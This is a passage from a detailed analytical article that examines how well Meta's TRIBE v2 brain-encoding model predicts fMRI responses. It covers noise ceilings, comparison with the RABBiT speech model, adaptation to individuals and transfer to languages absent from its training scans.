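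Inter-subject correlation can also understate an individual's ceiling. In large groups, according to Maier and colleagues, it approaches the person's true ceiling multiplied by the similarity between that person's repeatable response and the group's. Someone with a true ceiling of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.6 would score about 0.30 even in a very large group. A low score can come from a noisy scan or from responses that are consistent but differ from the group's, and inter-subject correlation cannot distinguish the two.

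A high R_group can also partly reflect things other than brain activity. If an alarming scene makes everyone's heart beat faster or draws everyone's eyes to the same corner of the screen, the effect on the BOLD signal recurs across people and remains after averaging. Maier and colleagues count such responses as signal that a model of the stimulus could predict. Part of TRIBE v2's score could therefore come from changes in pulse or gaze, and the published comparison does not control for this.

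### A smaller model does better on speech

In July 2026, Moussa and Toneva reported that their speech model RABBiT predicts some of the shared response that TRIBE v2 misses. RABBiT is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2. They trained it on the soundtrack of *Friends* and 234 hours of viewers' scans, about half as many hours as TRIBE v2 was trained on. It predicts responses in 30 brain regions, chosen mainly for their role in hearing and language, on a finer surface than TRIBE v2's.

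Moussa and Toneva tested both models on seven stories from Narratives and on the English recordings of *The Little Prince*. They report 324 participants, but an appendix shows that this number counts people once for each story they heard, with 275 from Narratives and 49 from the audiobook. The stories last between 7.5 and 56 minutes. The models predicted the group's average response, as in Meta's own test.

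RABBiT scored higher overall on both datasets. Its advantage was largest in auditory areas and in the language areas of the temporal lobe, on the side of the brain. The two models scored about the same in the language areas of the frontal lobe. TRIBE v2 scored higher in only one region, made up of the precuneus and the neighbouring posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back.

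The size of the advantage is known for two segments. Averaged over the language regions, RABBiT's correlation was 0.10 higher than TRIBE v2's for one Narratives story and 0.12 higher for the first section of the audiobook. These differences are large for a field in which a correlation of 0.2 can win a contest. Moussa and Toneva computed them while checking the effect of timing, because a prediction that runs a second or two early or late loses accuracy. When they shifted the alignment by one scan (1.5 or 2 seconds) in each direction, the gap stayed between 0.095 and 0.138, so a small timing error is unlikely to explain the result.

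The comparison also depends on whether Moussa and Toneva ran a competitor's model properly. They used Meta's official code and released weights, with the built-in five-second delay and no video input. Modality dropout during training had prepared the model to work without video. They then computed its whole-brain score on several Narratives stories and found it within the range Meta had published. This check would have exposed a serious mistake, such as a misaligned soundtrack, but not a problem that lowered the score only modestly.

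Two differences may have put TRIBE v2 at a disadvantage. Moussa and Toneva fed it the audio in pieces of about 62 seconds and joined the predictions, but it was trained on 100-second windows, so it had less context than it was built for, particularly near the joins. RABBiT was also trained directly for high correlation, the measure used in this test, as well as for small errors, while TRIBE v2 was trained only to minimize squared error. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 0.1, but a test with full-length windows would be easy to run.

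RABBiT's specialization is a more likely cause. Unlike TRIBE v2, it uses a speech model adjusted to brain data and learns separately for each region which moments of the soundtrack to use. In TRIBE v2, all regions share one sequence of numbers, which has limited room for sound because it also represents text and video. The exception, the precuneus, fits this explanation reasonably well. It responds more to the course of a story than to its sounds, and TRIBE v2 can get information about the story from Llama, whereas RABBiT has no language model. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by removing the text input from TRIBE v2 and checking whether its lead in the precuneus disappears.

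RABBiT receives no video, so the comparison covers only the two speech studies. It doesn't test how well TRIBE v2 predicts responses to films, where TRIBE v2 gets its best score. For speech, the comparison shows that the group average contains a good deal of predictable signal that TRIBE v2 misses.

### Why beating inter-subject correlation does not mean reaching the limit

RABBiT exceeded inter-subject correlation on both datasets, just as TRIBE v2 had exceeded most individuals. In the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, RABBiT's group score was about 0.55, roughly twice the inter-subject correlation of about 0.27. Inter-subject correlation is therefore not a noise ceiling (the maximum score a model can reach) for this score.

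Moussa and Toneva warn against this reading. They explain that inter-subject correlation is not a strict ceiling for a group score, because the model's prediction is free of the noise in an individual recording. They add that a model can exceed it when the group is small or the region responds very similarly in everyone. The formulas above show that the effect is more general. In the table, the model scores about twice as high as the typical person in both a group of nine and a group of 176.

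By a rough calculation, RABBiT's score of 0.55 corresponds to about 40% of the shared variance. The four longest Narratives stories had about 24 listeners each. In groups of that size, an inter-subject correlation of 0.27 implies that two listeners' responses correlate at about 0.10, and that a perfect model would score about 0.85. RABBiT's result is impressive for a model that had no data from these listeners, in a region where people respond alike, but more than half of the shared variance remains unexplained.

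The RABBiT paper also says in its abstract that the model surpasses predictions based on group averages. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the two scores are for different targets. Correlation is symmetric, so 0.27 describes both how well one listener predicts the group and how well the group predicts one listener. When the group predicts one listener, the target is a single scan, too noisy for any predictor to match closely, while RABBiT's 0.55 is for a much less noisy target. If both had to predict the average of a new group of 24 listeners, the existing group's average would score about 0.73 under the same assumptions, well above RABBiT.

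### Would more training data help?

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 becomes more accurate with more training data and that the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The gain was log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount to the score. Doubling becomes expensive quickly. The *Friends* viewers already supplied about 67 hours each, so the next step would take another 67 hours per person, and the one after that 134. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the limit of prediction is still some way off and that the model is well placed to benefit as public collections of brain scans grow.

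That conclusion goes beyond the measurement. The curve plots accuracy for participants in the *Friends* dataset against the number of training hours from each of them. It does not include scores for new people or show the effect of adding more participants or studies, which is how public collections mostly grow.

Recording more hours from the same people should improve predictions for new people up to a point. It reduces the noise in what the model learns about each training participant, but doesn't remove that participant's peculiarities. Averaging the four *Friends* viewers preserves their shared response but leaves a quarter of the variance of their individual deviations, whether after 67 hours or 670. Only adding people can reduce this further, and with 16 viewers a sixteenth of the variance would remain.

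Adding people from another study can also make a model worse. Moussa and Toneva trained a version of RABBiT on *Friends* plus about 63 hours of recordings of six people listening to stories from *The Moth*, taken from the same collection that Meta used. The average zero-shot score on four Narratives stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108, or by about 8%, even though those stories are much more like *The Moth* than *Friends*. The combined model did as well as the original on held-out *Friends* clips, which suggests that too little training wasn't the cause. A version with a full output layer for each person behaved similarly.

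A drop of 0.009 on four stories is small, and it may reflect how RABBiT combines datasets more than the data themselves. A model can use up capacity fitting differences in scanning and processing between studies. Moussa and Toneva conclude that mixing datasets needs more careful treatment. TRIBE v2 has a different design and might gain from the same mixture. But its training data come from four studies, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report how R_group changes when one of them is left out, so it is unknown whether the silent videos and three-second clips helped or hurt its predictions for new listeners.

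Accuracy on the training participants also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new ones. When Moussa and Toneva tried four widths for RABBiT's transformer, the training participants' scores on held-out *Friends* clips ranged only from 0.240 to 0.246. Scores for new listeners on the audiobook ranged from 0.083 to 0.110, so the best was about a third higher than the worst.

Results in the same appendix hint that training on more hours of data can considerably improve predictions for new people. RABBiT's final configuration scored 0.062 on the audiobook after training on 40% of the data. In another set of runs, for which Moussa and Toneva mention no such reduction, it scored 0.110, while its score on *Friends* clips rose only from 0.239 to 0.246. If the amount of data explains the difference, the additional hours improved predictions far more for new listeners than for the original viewers.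 The equivalent experiment for TRIBE v2 would be to retrain it with fewer hours, people or studies and plot R_group for each version.

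## How well does it predict one particular new person?

TRIBE v2's zero-shot prediction is the same for every new person, so it can match an individual's brain activity only as far as that person responds like others. Meta's researchers showed that fine-tuning on an hour or less of someone's scans makes the predictions more accurate, although part of that gain may have little to do with the individual.

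*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) confirmed that the public version gives identical predictions even for the four *Friends* viewers. Sahu and Pandey therefore had to train a separate ridge regression for each viewer to measure how closely different viewers' responses agree from moment to moment.

### Why individual scores are much lower than group scores

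d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared the zero-shot predictions with each test participant's own recording. They plot the scores as one dot per person and give no numbers in the text, but they do note that the model predicts the group average better than it predicts individuals. Most of that difference comes from the target.

In the earlier example based on HCP, viewers share 4.5% of the variance in each scan (ρ = 0.045), and the model's prediction correlates at 0.42 with the shared signal. Against one viewer's scan, the expected score is

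r_individual = 0.42 × √0.045 ≈ 0.09

The same prediction scores 0.40 against the average of 176 viewers. Even a perfect model of the shared response would score only about 0.21 (√0.045) against a typical viewer.

Part of what viewers do not share, called eᵢ in the earlier formula, may still be predictable. It is the sum of two parts:

eᵢ = dᵢ + nᵢ

Here dᵢ is the part of the response that is specific to person i and would recur if they watched the film again, and nᵢ is noise. A model can learn dᵢ only from that person's data. If dᵢ has variance δ, a model that predicted both dᵢ and the shared signal perfectly would score √(ρ + δ). If δ equaled ρ, the limit would rise from 0.21 to 0.30.

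Some people are also harder to predict than others, whichever model researchers use. In the Algonauts contest, the five best teams all scored lowest on the same one of the four participants. They scored between 0.166 and 0.180 for that person and between 0.200 and 0.238 for the other three.

### Fine-tuning on an hour or less of scans

To adapt the model to individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of each test participant's data and scored it on the other half. The training half was at most an hour long and averaged about 14 minutes per person in Narratives, 30 in HCP, 48 in Le Petit Prince and 56 in NNDb.

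The researchers trained all of TRIBE v2's own weights for a single pass through these data and gave each new person an output layer. At the size described in the paper, a full layer has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 24 million, so the 321 Narratives participants would have needed 7.6 billion in total. To save memory, the researchers split an average output layer into two smaller tables. The first is shared by everyone and compresses the transformer's output to 128 numbers. The second converts those numbers into a value for each vertex, and each person has their own copy with 2.6 million weights. The copies start out identical and diverge during training.

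Fine-tuning raised the scores significantly in all four datasets. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person.

Part of the improvement over zero-shot may come from adapting to the study rather than to the person. The paper describes an output block for all the participants in a test study, which suggests that the researchers fine-tuned on everyone in a study together. The small amount of data per person also suggests this. Fourteen minutes of data from one Narratives listener fill only about eight of the model's 100-second windows. The researchers used batches of 16, so one pass over that listener's data would have updated the weights only once, unless the windows overlapped.

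If the model was trained on all participants together, the transformer could also learn about the study's scanner, data processing and type of stimulus, which would help it predict every participant's responses. If one viewer's training half contained scenes from another viewer's test half, the model could have learned the group's response to those scenes. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not specify how they divided the data for this experiment. A simple control would be to fine-tune the model on other people from the same study and then test it on someone left out. Any further gain from adding that person's own scans would then be specific to them.

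### How demanding is the linear comparison?

The two- to four-fold advantage comes from comparing models that differ in both type and training data. The table shows which combinations d'Ascoli and colleagues tested on new individuals.

| Training data | Linear model | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 training participants only | Tested | Tested |
| The new person only | Tested | Not tested |
| The 25 participants, then the new person | Not tested | Tested |

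The published ratio compares TRIBE v2 in the last row with the linear model in the middle row. TRIBE v2 had already been trained on 451.6 hours of scans, while the linear model was trained on an hour at most. With 14 minutes of data, the linear model's last step alone had about 24 million weights to fit from roughly 820 time points, apparently without ridge regression's penalty on large weights.

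A model pretrained on other people and then adapted to a new person should predict that person better than one trained from scratch. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025) pretrained a different encoding model on three people and adapted it to a fourth. This worked better than training the same model from scratch on the fourth person, for every amount of data tested. Since both versions had the same basic design, the advantage came mainly from the pretraining on other people's brain responses.

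The fairer comparison for zero-shot TRIBE v2 is the zero-shot linear model. The paper's chart of individual scores includes that model, but the text doesn't give its score or discuss it. The equivalent comparison for fine-tuned TRIBE v2 would be a linear model trained on those 25 people and then fine-tuned, but the paper doesn't test one.

Linear models can do well when they learn from many people. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, trained several models on 107 HCP viewers and tested them on 32 others. One was MIRAGE, which like TRIBE v2 uses a transformer to predict brain activity from the stimulus alone. MIRAGE has 1.1 billion parameters and scored within about 1% of a ridge regression with 11 million. But it clearly beat the regression on two other datasets, so the benefit of a nonlinear model depends on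 the data.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained TRIBE v2 from scratch. In one test, they trained it on three of the four *Friends* viewers and tested it on the fourth. About 90% of the test material also appeared in training, so the person was nearly the only thing that changed. However, they show TRIBE v2's scores only in charts and do not report how well the same models predicted the three training viewers. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy falls just because the person is new.

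### How much can a model learn about one listener?

Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT, their smaller speech model, with varying amounts of data from each new person. In each brain region, RABBiT uses 100 spatial patterns to predict the response people share and 15 more to predict how an individual deviates from it. To adapt the model to a new listener, which they call calibration, the researchers start from the zero-shot prediction and adjust only the roughly 115,000 weights that determine how speech drives those 15 patterns.

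The names of the two parts are only approximate, because the "individual" part contains a good deal that people have in common. When Moussa and Toneva removed the averaged deviation from their zero-shot predictions, only about half of the predicted signal remained.

The main test used 19 people who had listened to the same 56-minute story. The researchers calibrated the model on the first 5 to 40 minutes of each person's scan and scored it on the last 10 minutes. They compared it with ridge regressions trained from scratch on the same calibration minutes. One used speech embeddings already adjusted to other people's brain data, and another used ordinary speech embeddings. The table shows the average change from the zero-shot score in auditory and language regions.

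| Data from the listener | RABBiT | Ridge, brain-adjusted embeddings | Ridge, ordinary embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | +21% | −17% | −30% |
| 10 minutes | +31% | +2% | −9% |
| 20 minutes | +48% | +28% | +6% |
| 30 minutes | +52% | +37% | +19% |
| 40 minutes | +56% | +49% | +26% |

A model trained from scratch on five minutes of data did worse than a prediction that used no data from the listener. By 40 minutes, the better of the two regressions had nearly caught up with RABBiT. Ordinary embeddings from an earlier layer of the speech model did almost as well, at +47%. So what a model has learned from other people helps most when the new person's scan is short.

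The same experiment shows that a ratio like Meta's depends on the amount of data. When Moussa and Toneva averaged the signal within each language region before scoring, RABBiT scored 0.176 and the ridge regression with ordinary embeddings scored 0.068 after five minutes of calibration, a ratio of 2.6. After 40 minutes, RABBiT scored 0.204 and the ridge regression 0.152, a ratio of 1.3. A two- to four-fold advantage over a model trained on very little data is therefore plausible, but it would probably shrink with longer scans.

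The percentages in the table make the gains look larger than they are in absolute terms. After five minutes, the average correlation in language regions rose from 0.139 to about 0.149. That is a 7% gain, but the table gives 21%, probably because the researchers averaged percentage changes, which gives regions with low scores a lot of influence. For example, a region that improves from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as a 100% gain.

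The largest gains were in higher language regions, including Broca's area in the frontal lobe and the angular gyrus, which is towards the back of the brain and helps process meaning. After ten minutes of calibration, predictions for the regions that benefited most had improved by 30% to 90%. Predictions improved less for early auditory areas, where listeners respond more alike. Moussa and Toneva conclude that individual differences in the higher regions have a structure that a model can learn.

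They had first identified these regions by correlating each listener's signal with the group average, once with that listener included in the average and once without. If the correlation dropped a lot when the listener was left out, they took that as a sign of an individual response. But noise alone also produces a large drop, because an average that includes a listener also includes that listener's noise.

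The calibration results are better evidence, because noise from the start of a scan cannot help predict its end. But they don't show how much of the gain is specific to each person. All 19 people heard the same narrator tell the same story in the same study, so calibration could also have adapted the model to the voice, the story or the recording conditions. Calibrating on one listener and testing on another would show how much of the gain transfers between people, but Moussa and Toneva do not report such a test. They got similar results with 18 people who heard a different story.

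Even an adapted model leaves most of one person's signal unexplained. In a separate test with about 25 minutes of calibration, RABBiT explained 4.8% of the variance in the region averages, and the ridge regression explained 2.7%. Moussa and Toneva estimated from the agreement between listeners that about 9.5% was explainable. A model that captured a person's individual responses could exceed 9.5%, because the estimate includes only what that person shares with others.

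Moussa and Toneva compared RABBiT with TRIBE v2 only in the zero-shot tests and did not fine-tune TRIBE v2 on the same listeners, so their results cannot show which model adapts better to a new person.

### Other ways to adapt to a person

A model can also use a person's most recent brain activity as an input, without further training. Zhao and colleagues gave a linear model the film's embeddings and the last eight measurements from the viewer's scan. The model predicted the next 32 measurements before receiving new ones. For HCP, which has one measurement per second, adding the recent brain activity raised the correlation by 0.023 in the visual network. The gain was nearly twice as large in two networks where people's responses are less alike. It was 0.045 in the control network, which is involved in directing attention and planning, and 0.042 in the default network, which is active when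 people follow a story or let their minds wander.

Some of that gain comes from the BOLD signal changing slowly. In the researchers' simulations, recent measurements alone predicted the next few almost perfectly when the blood response was slow. Such predictions don't require knowing how the person responds to films. The method also needs the person in a scanner, so it cannot replace a scan when researchers are planning an experiment.

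*The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Universal Brain Encoder, an earlier model for still images that addressed differences between both people and scanners. It is a single network trained on data from different people, studies and machines, and it learns a separate embedding for every voxel in every brain. Two voxels that respond to similar pictures can therefore have similar embeddings even if they lie in different places, whereas zero-shot TRIBE v2 matches people by anatomy alone. But the Universal Brain Encoder needs a new person's scans to learn embeddings for their voxels, so it is closer to TRIBE v2's fine-tuning than to its zero-shot mode.

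### People outside the datasets

Meta's researchers trained and tested TRIBE v2 on healthy adult volunteers, not children or patients, and they report no separate scores for older people. They leave brain development, disease and the diversity of the world's population to future work. Although the test participants numbered 695, they came from a few research studies and could still be very similar in age, health and background.

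The model could fail for other groups in several ways. It assumes a delay of about five seconds between stimulus and BOLD signal, so its score would fall for someone whose blood vessels respond more slowly, even if their neurons responded normally. After a stroke, the tissue at a given vertex may be dead, or another area may have taken over its function, but the zero-shot model would still predict a typical response there. A young child may not follow the plot of a film, but the model would use the same Llama embeddings as for an adult.

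The zero-shot prediction is a poor standard for identifying abnormal brain activity in a single patient, because healthy people's scans also depart from it. In the HCP example, a typical viewer's scan correlates with the prediction at only about 0.09. If the BOLD signal provides one independent value about every six seconds, chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.1 in a single parcel during a ten-minute clip. A healthy viewer could then easily get the same score as a patient whose brain does not respond to the film at all.

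## Does it work for languages absent from its brain data?

It probably does to some degree, at least for French, but Meta has published no score that shows it. Meta announced that TRIBE v2 can make predictions for new languages, and the test data include people who listened to a story in French or Mandarin. The best evidence for the claim comes from other encoding models, trained on brain responses to some languages and tested on others.

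### The French and Mandarin listeners in Meta's test data

The relevant test set is Le Petit Prince, a dataset in which 112 participants each heard the book in their native language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that 49 heard it in English at Cornell University, 35 in Mandarin at Jiangsu Normal University and 28 in French at NeuroSpin, a French brain-imaging centre. Each version lasts a little under 100 minutes.

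D'Ascoli and colleagues evidently used all three language versions, because they list 112 people and 4.8 hours of audio, about three times the length of the book. But they pool the three languages in their results and give no separate scores in the paper's text, tables or captions. Meta's readme on Hugging Face doesn't give scores by language either, and it doesn't list the languages the model supports.

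A pooled score can hide a large difference between languages. Suppose the model's predictions correlated at 0.15 with the scans of the English listeners and at 0.05 with everyone else's. The average over all 112 people would be 0.094, the same as if the model had scored 0.094 in every language.

The pooled result hints at some success outside English. TRIBE v2 came closer to the group average than most individual listeners did, and English listeners were only 44% of the total. If the researchers compared each listener with the model's score for that listener's language, the model must have come closer than at least eight people who heard French or Mandarin. This is weak evidence, because a single scan is so noisy that a model can come closer to the average by explaining only a few percent of what listeners share.

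Two other results don't show whether TRIBE v2 works for languages absent from its brain data. Fine-tuning improved the scores for Le Petit Prince, but it used scans of people listening to French and Mandarin, so those languages were no longer new to the model. Moussa and Toneva compared TRIBE v2 with their own speech model using only the English recordings of the book.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

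Meta's claim concerns only the brain recordings, so a language can count as new even if the frozen text and speech models were trained on large amounts of it.

All the speech in the training recordings is English. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report which languages the participants grew up with. This matters most for the four *Friends* viewers, who were scanned in Montreal, where most people speak French. If some of the four learned English as a second language, the model's predictions of a typical response to English are based partly on second-language listeners. Even so, the training data include no brain responses to French speech.

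The frozen models were trained on many more languages. Meta officially supports English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai for Llama 3.2, but not Chinese. It says the training text also included other languages. English still dominates, and Meta put multilingual text at about 8% of the training data for the Llama 3 family. Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0, the speech model, was trained on 4.5 million hours of recordings in more than 143 languages.

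Both frozen models had relevant training for French, so the open question is whether the mapping from embeddings to brain activity also works for French. For Mandarin, the text embeddings may also be worse. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have far less written text than either, so it would be much bolder to claim that TRIBE v2 can make zero-shot predictions for them. Nobody has reported a zero-shot test of TRIBE v2 on one of these languages.

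If users start from written text, the programs that turn it into speech and then transcribe that speech must also support the language. Meta's researchers avoided this problem in their simulated experiments by translating French test sentences into English.

### How a mapping learned in English could work in French

A multilingual language model uses the same weights for every language. During training, sentences with the same meaning tend to develop similar embeddings, whatever language they are in. For example, "The sheep ate the flower" and its French translation, "Le mouton a mangé la fleur", share no words but tend to have similar embeddings.

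In a simplified form, the embedding x of a sentence s in language L is a sum of three parts:

x_L(s) = c(s) + o_L + f_L(s)

Here c(s) is the content, which is the same in every language. The offset o_L is a constant that marks the text as French, say, and f_L(s) is whatever else depends on the wording. An encoding model with linear weights W, fitted to English listeners, would make this prediction for a French sentence:

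W·x_FR(s) = W·c(s) + W·o_FR + W·f_FR(s)

The offset adds the same amount to the prediction throughout the story, so it doesn't change the correlation. The last term acts as noise if it is unrelated to the brain signal. When the content accounts for a fraction q of the prediction's variance, this noise multiplies the correlation by √q. Even if q were 0.5, the prediction would keep 71% of the correlation the content alone would give, so the embeddings of two languages can differ considerably before transfer fails.

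TRIBE v2's transformer is not linear, so an unfamiliar offset could also change how it combines information over time. Input size could be a problem too, because TRIBE v2 adds up the word embeddings within each half-second, and the sum depends on how the transcript divides speech into words. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and a transcript that treated each character as a word would add more embeddings to each sum. The transformer might then receive larger inputs than any it received in training.

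There is good evidence that embeddings share content across languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) tested this with three versions of BERT, an older type of language model, each trained on text in only one language (English, Chinese or French). They matched about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince* across the three languages, used half of them to find the rotation that best lined up one model's embeddings with another's, and checked the fit on the other half. Relative to untrained models, the correlation averaged 0.115. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last.

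These correlations are low, but the three models had no training text in common. Zada and colleagues also compared sentences directly, without a rotation, in a multilingual version of BERT, and similarity across languages again peaked in the middle layers. TRIBE v2 takes input from groups of layers in Llama, some of which are probably more language-specific. Because all of its training speech was English, it could have learned to rely on features that predict brain activity well in English but poorly in other languages.

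### What sound alone could contribute

A model could also predict part of the brain's response to an unfamiliar language from its sound alone, because the auditory cortex responds to loudness, pitch and the rhythm of syllables and pauses, which vary in speech in any language.

Zada and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Honey and colleagues (2012) that separated the two kinds of response. Russian speakers and English speakers who knew no Russian listened to the same Russian story. The two groups' brain activity was similar only in the auditory cortex. The researchers then compared Russian speakers who heard the story in Russian with English speakers who heard it in English. The sounds differed but the meaning was the same, and brain activity was similar in temporal, frontal and medial parietal regions (medial parietal regions are on the inner surface of the brain, towards the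 back).

TRIBE v2 could therefore score well in French listeners' auditory cortex with Wav2Vec-Bert alone. The same might be true for Russian played to someone who doesn't understand it. A score averaged over the whole cortex would mix success at predicting responses to sound with success at predicting responses to meaning.

In tests on the *Friends* viewers, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained the model with one input at a time. Text alone gave a lower average score than sound or video alone, but it was the best single input in the language areas and in large parts of the prefrontal cortex. Honey's results suggest that a test of a new language should focus on those areas. If Llama's embeddings failed completely for Mandarin, the average over the whole cortex might fall only moderately even as predictions for those areas became much less accurate.

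### Direct evidence from 21 languages

The strongest evidence that brain predictions can transfer to new languages comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study. *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, November 2026) reported that encoding models trained on some languages predicted responses to languages they had not been trained on. Neuroscientists already knew that all languages activate the same brain areas. The MIT team wanted to find out whether those areas also process different languages in the same way, as Veerakone (2026) explains in *Many languages, one common neural code*. The study covered 21 languages, including Italian, Turkish, Korean, Arabic and Marathi, according to Pace (2026) in *Il cervello umano usa un codice universale per comprendere tutte le lingue*.

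The team described the design in an earlier abstract, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025). The first of its two studies used existing scans of people listening to a short passage in their native language, with 12 languages in all. The team took embeddings of the passages' words from 20 multilingual language models and used them to fit linear encoding models of activity in the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They predicted responses to each language with encoding models trained on the other 11.

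In the preprint, the average correlation was about 0.22 for a left-out language, against 0.23 for models trained and tested on the same language. These numbers depend on averaging. The team combined all voxels, areas and participants into one signal per language, which removes much of the noise.

The second study is closer to TRIBE v2's situation. The team scanned speakers of nine further languages and predicted their responses with encoding models trained on other data, including three datasets in English. The predictions transferred to the new languages even though people in some of these datasets had read single sentences instead of listening to a passage. A mapping learned only from English speakers can therefore work for other languages, at least for the averaged signal of the language network.

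Transfer between languages worked best with language models that gave translated sentences similar embeddings, as the equation above would predict. Models that predict the next word, as Llama does, gave the best results within a language. Word length and word frequency did not explain the transfer, and the team found no evidence that similar grammar or sound systems did. They concluded that the shared component is probably meaning. The revised abstract of the preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, refers to a component that "appears to be related to a shared meaning space", while the published abstract makes the claim directly.

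### How far the 21-language result reaches

The study covers many languages but few people. It had 24 participants for the 12 existing languages and 27 for the nine new ones, or two or three people per language, according to a copy of the first preprint's abstract posted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Guo and colleagues say each person heard only about four and a half minutes of speech.

Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the *Little Prince* study by Zada and colleagues, reviewed the first preprint in April 2025. In *Open reviews* (2025), he called the results "compelling overall" but raised several problems with the analysis, one of which affects the comparison of 0.22 with 0.23. As he understood the method, the models for a single language were trained and tested on the same few people, while the models for a left-out language were tested on new people but trained on much more data. Testing on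 new people should lower the score, and training on more data should raise it, so the small gap doesn't show that changing the language alone lowers accuracy by only 4%.

Another problem is that the team located each person's language network with an English localizer, a short experiment that shows which brain areas respond to English. Nastase worried that this could favour voxels that respond to several languages, and so exaggerate what the languages share. Using an English localizer means that all participants understood English, so the result may not apply to people who speak only Vietnamese or only Turkish. Knowing English could also make participants' responses more alike.

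The team also left out languages whose two or three listeners did not respond alike. Nastase noted that about a third of the correlations between such listeners were negative, and thought the rule might have removed two thirds of the original data. Excluding unreliable recordings is reasonable when testing whether a model can predict a signal, since there has to be a signal to predict, but the scores then describe the clearest recordings and not a typical speaker of each language. Nastase also questioned the chance baseline. If the team had shuffled the time points at random, the shuffling would have destroyed the slow drift of the BOLD signal and made real predictions look better by comparison.

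These comments are on the first version of the paper, which the team revised before *Nature Neuroscience* published it. None of them gives a reason to think the transfer isn't real. The second study used new people, new scans and different training data, so the selection of recordings in the first study cannot explain its results.

### The same book in three languages

Zada and colleagues used the recordings in Meta's test set, which have many more listeners per language and much longer scans. They fitted an encoding model to each listener with embeddings from the BERT model for that listener's language. They compared the predictions with the average response of people who had heard the same sentences in another language.

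Predictions based on English listeners also matched the brain responses of French and Chinese listeners in most of the regions where they worked for other English listeners. The maps of accuracy within and across languages correlated at 0.974, which measures how similar the patterns were across the brain, not how strong the predictions were. Overall scores were slightly lower across languages, and they dropped significantly in the early auditory cortex and the neighbouring superior temporal gyrus, where the sounds of a particular language matter most.

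TRIBE v2 would have to process French, which this test did not require. The encoding model for an English listener received the English text, and the researchers compared its output with French listeners' brain responses. The result is evidence that English and French listeners respond alike to the same content, but TRIBE v2 would also need French embeddings that its English-trained weights can use.

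In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers did change the input. They trained a model on text in the listener's native language, using embeddings from multilingual BERT, then replaced the text with a translation into one of 57 other languages. Accuracy depended on how similar the two languages were. Embeddings of Germanic languages worked better than others for English listeners, as did embeddings of Romance languages for French listeners. Most of the translations were made by machine from the English text, which may have made the languages look more alike than they are.

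All of these comparisons across languages also use different listeners for each language. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) describes a study that avoids this problem by having English–Chinese bilinguals read stories in both languages. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in both, with finer differences that depended systematically on the language. A model trained only on English could capture what the languages share but would miss those differences.

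### The language model's main language matters

Guo and colleagues also analysed the *Little Prince* recordings and found that the language model's own training data had a large effect. They took embeddings from seven language models and fitted a separate ridge regression for each voxel. The key comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design whose text was about 55% Chinese. The table shows four of the seven models, with each score as a fraction of the noise ceiling for that language.

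| Language model | Main training language | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | Multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R Large | Multilingual | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

English speakers' brains are not simply easier to predict, because Baichuan2 reversed the order and did better on Mandarin than on English. The two multilingual models did about equally well in all three languages, so the Mandarin recordings themselves are not the problem.

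The recordings for each language came from a different scanner and institution, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The ceilings of 0.251 for English, 0.234 for Mandarin and 0.243 for French suggest that the recordings were similar in quality. The researchers estimated these ceilings from inter-subject correlation, which is not a strict upper limit, so the fractions are more useful for comparing languages than as shares of a true maximum.

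Guo and colleagues fitted new regressions for each language, so the table measures only how useful the embeddings are. In a separate test, they trained on English listeners and predicted the responses of the others. Predictions kept 73% of the within-language accuracy for French and 52% for Mandarin, a considerably larger loss than in the MIT preprint, where transfer was nearly perfect. The MIT team trained on 11 languages at once in its first study, while Guo and colleagues trained on one, as Meta did.

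Guo and colleagues also found that predictions from English-dominant models got worse the more a language's grammar differed from English. The decline was 2.3 times as steep in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area and helps process grammar, as in the posterior temporal lobe, which is more involved in word meaning. Each slope is based on only three languages, and they treat the pattern as a hypothesis. They found no such effect for multilingual models. The MIT team tested only multilingual models, which would explain why it also found no effect of grammatical similarity.

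The two lines of research are compatible, because listeners' brains can respond to the same meaning in similar ways even if a language model represents that meaning well in one language and badly in another. TRIBE v2's result would then depend heavily on how well Llama represents the language. LLaMA-2 reached 82% of its English score in French and 59% in Mandarin, even with regressions fitted to each language. Llama 3.2 is newer and officially supports French, so its scores may drop less, but nobody has published the equivalent figures. Researchers could learn little about Chinese speakers' brains from a poor Mandarin score, because a better-suited language model can predict the same data well.

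### A test that would settle the claim

Meta or an outside group could test the claim without new scans, because the *Little Prince* recordings are public and TRIBE v2 can run without text or without sound.

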